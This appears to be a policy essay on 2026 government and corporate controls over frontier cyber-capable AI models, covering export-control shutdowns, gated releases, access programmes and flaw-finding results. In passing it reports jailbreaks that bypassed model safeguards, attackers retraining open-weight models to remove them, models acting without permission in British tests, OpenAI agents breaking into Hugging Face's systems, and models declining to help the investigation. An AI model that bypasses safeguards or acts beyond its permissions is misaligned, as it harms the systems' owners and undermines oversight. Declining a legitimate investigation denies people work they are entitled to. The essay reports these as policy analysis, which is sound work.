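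Parts of the order would also help defenders. It directed agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, which addresses the bottleneck that Glasswing's partners ran into.

Developers do not have to take part in the framework. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. But that limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that the promise not to license models did not cover export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department used its export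 control powers ten days after the president signed the order.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

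The order about foreigners took effect at once, which left Anthropic no time to check passports. Because it couldn't tell which users were foreign, it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Business users are even harder to identify, because a request from an American company's coding tool may come from a Canadian engineer or an automated agent working for her. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

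The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that evening, said officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed they were worried about a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would prevent every leading developer from releasing new models, since none can prevent every jailbreak.

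The evidence was Amazon's report on a jailbreak its researchers had found. Weaker models could produce everything the jailbreak did, and according to Anthropic, these models included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Shutting down Fable 5 therefore took little or nothing away from an attacker who wanted those results, since an American export order could not block access to Kimi.

According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were about to follow. That worry was a better argument for the shutdown than the results themselves. It was reasonable, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and researchers had bypassed some of them almost immediately. But justifying a shutdown would take evidence that the technique could be extended to the dangerous tasks, such as chaining exploits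 together, and nobody has published any. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it also reports that CAISI's testers judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In practice, the exemption covered a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for access. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted a short list of defenders more than they trusted classifiers.

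On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its stricter classifier. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
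- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the industry, including a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Some of these commitments continued existing work, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. But it made the commitments while negotiating the return of its two best products, so it's unclear how much it would have offered otherwise.

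### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

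The second provision is about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, so it is a poor basis for a directive that covered every foreigner in the world. Under the directive, a Canadian engineer in Seattle lost access.

A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that put remote use of cloud software outside export control. A bill pending in Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its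 sponsors think the government lacks that power now.

The department could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay compares this to compiled code, which the rules on deemed exports exclude even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

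Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the company had much less to gain from a ruling.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. The government may have had good classified reasons, but outsiders cannot check them. The fix, a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, suggests that the technique was the main concern.

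### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 about a month after the company began showing the model to officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

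On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The procedure was informal, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). No one published the criteria, and a rejected company had nowhere to appeal.

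CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of its own testing anyway, so the government may have delayed the public launch very little. The effect of the approvals is less clear, because neither side has reported that officials rejected a customer or that the tests found a problem.

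The two sides also disagreed about whether this was approval. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases. That accurately describes the executive order. But Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the order's procedure. A developer that had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight had good reason to think a government request would be hard to refuse.

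### The government as a customer

The agencies that restrict these models also want to use them. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and the June order directs officials to help federal agencies get covered models for defence. The NSA is in the most delicate position because its director decides which models qualify for review, while the agency also spies on foreign networks. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model during the 30 days but leaves the terms to be agreed later. Unless those terms forbid it, an intelligence agency could use the month to collect flaws for its own operations.

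The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic show how a dispute over sales can become a regulatory one. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to AIChief, while OpenAI signed a deal with the department. When Anthropic's contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other suppliers. Yet from April, Anthropic worked with other parts of the government, including national security agencies, on the approach that became the June order. By late June, Commerce was restoring access to Mythos 5 for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

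This does not show that the June directive was retaliation, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are evidence against it, since OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the talks with Commerce and that his absence reduced friction. A well-designed approval process would not depend on which executive took part.

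### Secret rules, delay and favours

By early August the administration had a draft of the voluntary framework, and on 4 August it went through the draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

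Nolan's sources said that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit nearly finished models, and their own staff would have limited access to them during the review. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, appeared to fall outside the framework. Their exclusion may hurt American open-weight developers if customers prefer products the government has reviewed.

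There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear. But the government could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a review lasts and how to contest the result, without revealing the tests. In September a coalition ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity made much the same distinction in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards and structure to be made public, because the process includes the power to deny the public access.

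Delay is a more practical complaint. Two days after the June directive, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that the directive had taken the best models away from defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster warned that the halt would give companies less time to prepare before attackers caught up. The harm in June was limited because the first Mythos 5 users were cleared to return after two weeks and could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. A routine 30-day review would do more harm because it would delay every covered model while open-weight developers carried on as before.

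Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would compete for "political favors" instead of customers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of informal licensing without consistent rules. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 also allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. These critics mostly object to officials' discretion, so a supporter of government approval can agree with them and conclude that Congress should write the rules.

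### What the companies would accept

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept some government involvement. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. It later added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" and did not want customer-by-customer access to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them.

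Anthropic's idea of a fair process became clearer in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public.

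Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The draft would override several state laws on frontier AI and would not let the department set safety standards. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

A court hearing would protect well against the kind of letter Anthropic received in June, but it would lose much of the intended benefit of government approval. If officials know something about an attacker that the developer does not, a judge who owes their assessment no deference may give it too little weight, and a dangerous model could stay on sale while the parties argue. A compromise would let officials impose a short emergency halt and require them to justify it in court within days.

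### The law in December 2026

No federal law in force requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The June order binds agencies but lets developers decline. The government can still use its export control power, though there are doubts about the scope of that power. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI.

The White House added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

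The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies must set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These commitments may improve decisions about access, but they leave those decisions to the companies.

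Three proposals in Congress would change that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
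| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Whether officials must approve a model or can only block it matters most when they are slow or unsure. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until officials approve it, while a power only to block would let the model go on sale unless they act in time.

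The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In the invented example at the start, liability would raise the $10 billion that the developer has to pay, bringing its interests closer to the public's. But it would cover models' unintended actions, which are different from a criminal's deliberate misuse of a model.

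Hashim and colleagues describe powers over models, but nothing like the approval of individual customers that OpenAI went through in June. A narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu presents the bill partly as a remedy for the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

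Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos in seven months, from April to November 2026.

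## The case against private gatekeepers and for wider access

Until Congress acts, a few companies will keep deciding who may use the most capable models. Many security researchers and advocates of open models object, for four reasons: the developers exaggerate the danger, they restrict access to help sales, they have no standing to decide who may defend themselves, and many independent defenders would do better than a closed group. Critics often combine these arguments, although the first is hard to reconcile with the third. If a free model can do what Mythos does, a security firm loses little when Anthropic turns it away.

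### Whether cheaper models would do

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, who founded Aisle, a company that has used AI to find flaws in open-source software since mid-2025, complains that Anthropic described several jobs as though they were one. A bug-hunting system has to choose which files to examine, spot a flaw, check that it is real and write a repair. An attacker also needs an exploit. Fort argues that most of these jobs depend more on the system built around a model than on the model. Aisle gave small open-weight models the pieces of code that contained some of the best-known flaws Mythos had found, and the models recovered much of Anthropic's analysis. If cheap models can spot flaws well enough, a defender can afford to run them over everything. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where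 to look.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered a post from Aisle with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *Mythos Drama*. Fort is more careful. He calls Anthropic's results real and says his experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the small models needed very detailed context, including where to look, which is much of the work in a large program.

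Exploits are a bigger problem for the argument. Fort concedes that Mythos-class models seem to be ahead at the inventive part of writing them, and Anthropic's Firefox experiment supports this. He replies that defenders need exploits much less often than they need to find, sort and repair flaws. But if he is right, the restrictions look fairly well aimed, because defenders can do most of their work with models already on sale, while attackers are denied the part they can't easily get elsewhere. Critics who use Fort's results to show that Mythos is nothing special can't also use them to show that defenders badly need it.

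*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that Anthropic restricted one model, Mythos, while the capability spread elsewhere within weeks, as security firms got comparable results by running several older models together. The institute does not think Anthropic overhyped Mythos. If the capability did spread that fast, the restriction achieved little. But Anthropic only ever claimed to be buying time, so if the spread took many months, the company could accept the whole argument and still restrict Mythos.

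### Danger as an advertisement

Six days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, since reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. But in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) also wrote that the people panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. These views are compatible, because a company can use a real danger for publicity.

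Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, which transfers data over networks and runs in phones, cars and televisions. That made curl an obvious candidate for Glasswing's open-source programme. Stenberg accepted an offer of access and signed the contract, but never received access. Somebody who had Mythos eventually scanned curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team reviewed them for some hours and judged only one to be a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

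Stenberg acknowledges that it is hard to judge a bug-finder on one very well-tested program. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Later, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. In November, 45 more reports from the scanner arrived in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as plain bugs. One report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic's tools can evidently find serious flaws that others have missed, but they also label too many things as vulnerabilities.

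Anthropic could have weakened the marketing charge by publishing more. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, compares the April announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported 89% agreement between Mythos and its security contractors on how severe the findings were, but didn't report the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos found hundreds of flaws by itself or also produced thousands of false reports for experts to sort through. Schneier and Lie still took the decision to withhold the model as evidence that Anthropic was serious.

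### Kingmakers

Selective access could help a developer's sales even if the developer exaggerates nothing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm with Mythos may build products that a firm without it can't match. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A firm that wants access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and perhaps to withhold criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security tools, so they compete with some of the companies they choose between.

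Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and describing a model as too dangerous for ordinary customers can appeal to investors. In June, just after announcing its plans for a listing, Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* described the model as dangerous, "but not TOO dangerous to give to more organizations".

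In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Graham Helton, a security researcher who does authorised break-in work, suggests a legal motive for verification. He compares it with the checks that American banks must make on their customers. The law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, and a bank could not defend itself by deliberately ignoring it. If a court considers whether an AI company is liable for a hack, a company with a verification programme can point to it in its defence. Helton can't tell whether Anthropic was thinking of lawsuits or of safety. He was approved within days in April, and found that the model would still do work the programme forbade.

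These motives are plausible, but developers could have them whether or not the model is dangerous. If developers restricted access only to sell more, they should loosen the restrictions once they start to lose customers over them. By September, they were under commercial pressure to do so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's updated models addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. On the same day, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's decision is hard to explain by a sales motive. Anthropic's fits one, though it also fits the company's account that it had built more precise classifiers.

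The charge that developers act as kingmakers holds even if they are sincere, because choosing which security firms get access shifts business from one firm to another. Publishing the selection criteria would help, as would barring the team that approves applicants from selling anything, and neither requires giving the model to everyone.

### Standing to choose

Schneier and Lie object most to Anthropic deciding unilaterally which critical infrastructure gets defended first. They argue that the company has limited staff and expertise and will miss things. When it misses something in the software that runs a hospital, people who had no say in its decisions will suffer the consequences.

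Schneier and Lie also argue that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as web browsers and the Linux kernel. Glasswing's partners make this kind of software. Models probably do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there, but fifty technology companies can't supply the same expertise to defenders. Schneier and Lie therefore want structured access for academic researchers and specialists in such fields, which they say need not mean making Mythos widely available.

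OpenAI made a similar objection while restricting access to its own cyber models. In April its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. He was introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the Mythos restrictions, and about two weeks afterwards OpenAI put GPT-5.5-Cyber into a limited preview. This inconsistency is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. If anything, it suggests that a company holding such a model finds some restriction hard to avoid.

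OpenAI says in its defence that it checks applicants against stated criteria instead of hand-picking them. It also agrees, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that decisions about frontier risks should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". Anthropic likewise wrote when it launched Glasswing that no single organisation could do the work. The best defence for both companies is that no public body was ready in April to allocate a dangerous model, so picking the users themselves was probably their least bad choice. That defence gets weaker as time passes, because the companies could have used the time to help set up something better.

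### Proposals for someone else to decide

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. It wants shared standards across the industry to protect developers as well as applicants. A developer that negotiates its access rules alone with a government is easy to pressure, and following an agreed standard would let it refuse special demands more credibly. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the American executive order with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials may demand information and evaluate a model.

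BSA (2026), a software trade group, also wants a "structured and predictable process" for early access, but it presents Glasswing and OpenAI's programme as examples to follow. So people can agree that the process should be predictable and still disagree about whether the developer should run it.

Schneier and Lie propose independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would require an independent evaluation before any frontier model launches, then give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Any decision to block or release a model would be time-limited and reversible.

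Google has proposed a review body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the proposal leaves open who would pay for the body and whether a developer could refuse it access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the government's own evaluations, run by CAISI, may be rigorous but are not free of industry influence either. It calls for research capacity outside both the companies and the intelligence agencies.

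These proposals mostly cover how to judge models, not how to choose between applicants. Suppose a company that makes insulin pumps applies for a restricted model and the developer turns it down. A useful appeal would need written reasons, a deadline and a reviewer with no financial stake in the result. It would also need to answer the developer's complaint that the reviewer is using its computing power and exposing it to lawsuits if the customer turns out to be a criminal. A public allocator could pay for the computing and take on some of the liability, but then taxpayers would share the risk. Without an arrangement like this, a developer has good reason to resist any body that can order it to grant access.

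### Many defenders with open weights

Advocates of open weights would remove the access controls. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and distributing the fix. An open project shares these stages among many people, whereas only the vendor can see and fix the code of a closed product, so everyone depends on one organisation. Secrecy also protects closed code less than it did, because AI can increasingly work out what a compiled program does.

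Much of this supports open source code but doesn't show that a model's weights should be public. Linux is open source, and its maintainers can repair it with Mythos, a closed model. Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, and Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that Aisle found six of them, more than any other security organisation. That is good evidence for having many independent defenders, but Aisle combines proprietary and open models (Axios, 2026, *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*), so it isn't clear how much the open weights contributed.

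Hugging Face, which hosts open models for others to download, makes a better argument, based on control. A bank or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, train it on confidential records and inspect what it does, without sending anything to an outside company. The developer can't refuse a request or cut off access. Hugging Face needed this control when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. American frontier models declined to help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). R Street makes the same point about countries. After Washington took Fable 5 offline, a developer in Nairobi had reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

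Open-weight models also free attackers from a provider's monitoring. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that hackers who used hosted models had to work inside a "panopticon", because the provider logged everything and could later expose their methods and targets. He says GLM-5.2 ended this, since anyone with eight high-end chips can run it unobserved and retrain it to agree to any request. People on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but noted that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

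Saxe wants the best closed models to reach as many defenders and security vendors as possible, even if attackers sometimes get access too, because the developer can at least monitor how they are used. One can therefore reject both Glasswing's short list and open weights. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) relies on a similar distinction. It warns that the company's most permissive models may come with limits on uses the company cannot see, of which running a downloaded model is the extreme case.

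Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks that relying on one private company to secure the world's infrastructure is "not a tenable equilibrium". But his April Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also calls it a blessing that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months. He roughly estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips and $10,000 a day, which would keep it from most amateurs. Even so, he grants that cyber abuse might be the red line past which releasing weights becomes "morally grey", but he opposes a general ban, which he thinks would hand the technology to another country.

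Z.ai took a middle course between restricted access and open release. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 with the slogan that an open world "must also have an open shield", but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards and gave selected security partners the model first. This is a partner programme with a fixed end date, but Z.ai cannot reverse the final release, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used the weights.

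Advocates of openness have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that after the break-in Hugging Face proposed a "settlement" in which OpenAI would give $100 million. Artzi thinks the money looked like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. Aisle now advertises its product as "Mythos" at home. A sales motive no more refutes these critics than it refutes Anthropic's warning.

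### Too early even for partners

Other critics think the partner programmes already let too many people in. Few have said this directly about Glasswing, but their proposals imply it. ControlAI, a campaign group, asked in 2025 for a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after development, so a company could not give others access to a dangerous model on its own judgement. Third Way, which is milder, likes giving defenders access first but wants independent evaluation before any launch, whereas Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for weeks before the public knew of the programme.

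A trustworthy partner can still have its accounts stolen, or use a model that acts without permission, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in the British tests in July. Hugging Face, which favours openness, shares this worry and advises against agents that work with almost no human approval. It reads Anthropic's own documents as showing that Mythos can work that way. Partner programmes also tend to grow. Glasswing went from about fifty organisations to about two hundred in two months, so a weakness that seems tolerable in April may matter much more by June.

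Anthropic could answer that defenders would lose their head start by waiting. That answer is strong if "proven" means that no jailbreak can ever succeed, because no developer could meet that standard. It is much weaker against a demand for specific tests, run by someone other than the developer, before any partner gets access. A few weeks of outside testing would use up little of a head start that Anthropic expected to last 6 to 12 months. But an American licence would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai, and the partners would lose more of their lead over them the longer the tests took.

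## Does a head start make software safer before others catch up?

Supporters of giving chosen defenders early access to a model want them to fix widely used software before attackers get a similar tool. Whether this works depends on how many serious flaws the defenders find, how many fixes reach users in time, and how long attackers take to catch up. Most published figures count the flaws found, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

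### What AI has found and what people have fixed

Anthropic published its first Glasswing results on 22 May, six weeks after announcing the programme. Most partners had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has reported figures for Codex Security, its tool for scanning customers' code. OpenAI also pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers through a project called Patch the Planet, and Trail of Bits keeps a running count for the project in *Issues found*.

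| Effort | Found | Fixed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, to 22 May | Over 10,000 high or critical | Not stated | Partners and Anthropic |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Mozilla |
| Cloudflare, its own systems | 2,000, of which 400 high or critical | Not stated | Cloudflare |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 | 629 | Anthropic |
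| Claude Security, first three weeks | Not stated | Over 2,100 | Anthropic |
| Codex Security, March to June | Not stated | 70,000 according to human reviewers, over 500,000 according to automatic checks | OpenAI |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 reports | 466 | Trail of Bits |

Mozilla's result is the most convincing, because Mozilla repaired what it found and Firefox normally updates itself. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. That comparison is rough, since Mozilla had more practice by then and may have spent more effort on the second search. Mythos Preview also missed some flaws. GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, though some of them may have been in newer code.

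Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's security team thinks the model raises fewer false alarms than human testers do, but it gives no figure from an earlier tool for comparison.

Finding many flaws does not show that defenders needed a restricted model. In March, a month before Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said that Codex Security had found nearly 800 critical flaws and more than 10,500 high-severity ones in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). Those flaws were probably easier to find than flaws in a browser or an operating system, because few companies' code has had as much scrutiny.

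Most of the repairs in the table also came from models that ordinary customers could buy. Claude Security was using Opus 4.7 when its customers made their 2,100 repairs. Those customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually have to wait for volunteers. But neither company says how serious these flaws were, so the totals are a poor guide to how much harm the repairs prevented. The table probably also understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. They can't see the repairs that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products.

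### Who decides that a flaw is serious

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62%, deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were both real and serious. This estimate assumes that the unchecked reports are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones.

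Maintainers rate flaws more strictly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic does not say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and reviewers would have downgraded them at the same rate as in the open-source sample, about 6,200 would still be serious.

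The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate has risen from about 91% in August, but this may not mean that the models became more accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August totals as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By November, reviewed findings had risen by 1,368 and confirmed ones by 1,433. New reviews alone can't produce more confirmations than reviews, so Anthropic must have reclassified or removed some earlier results.

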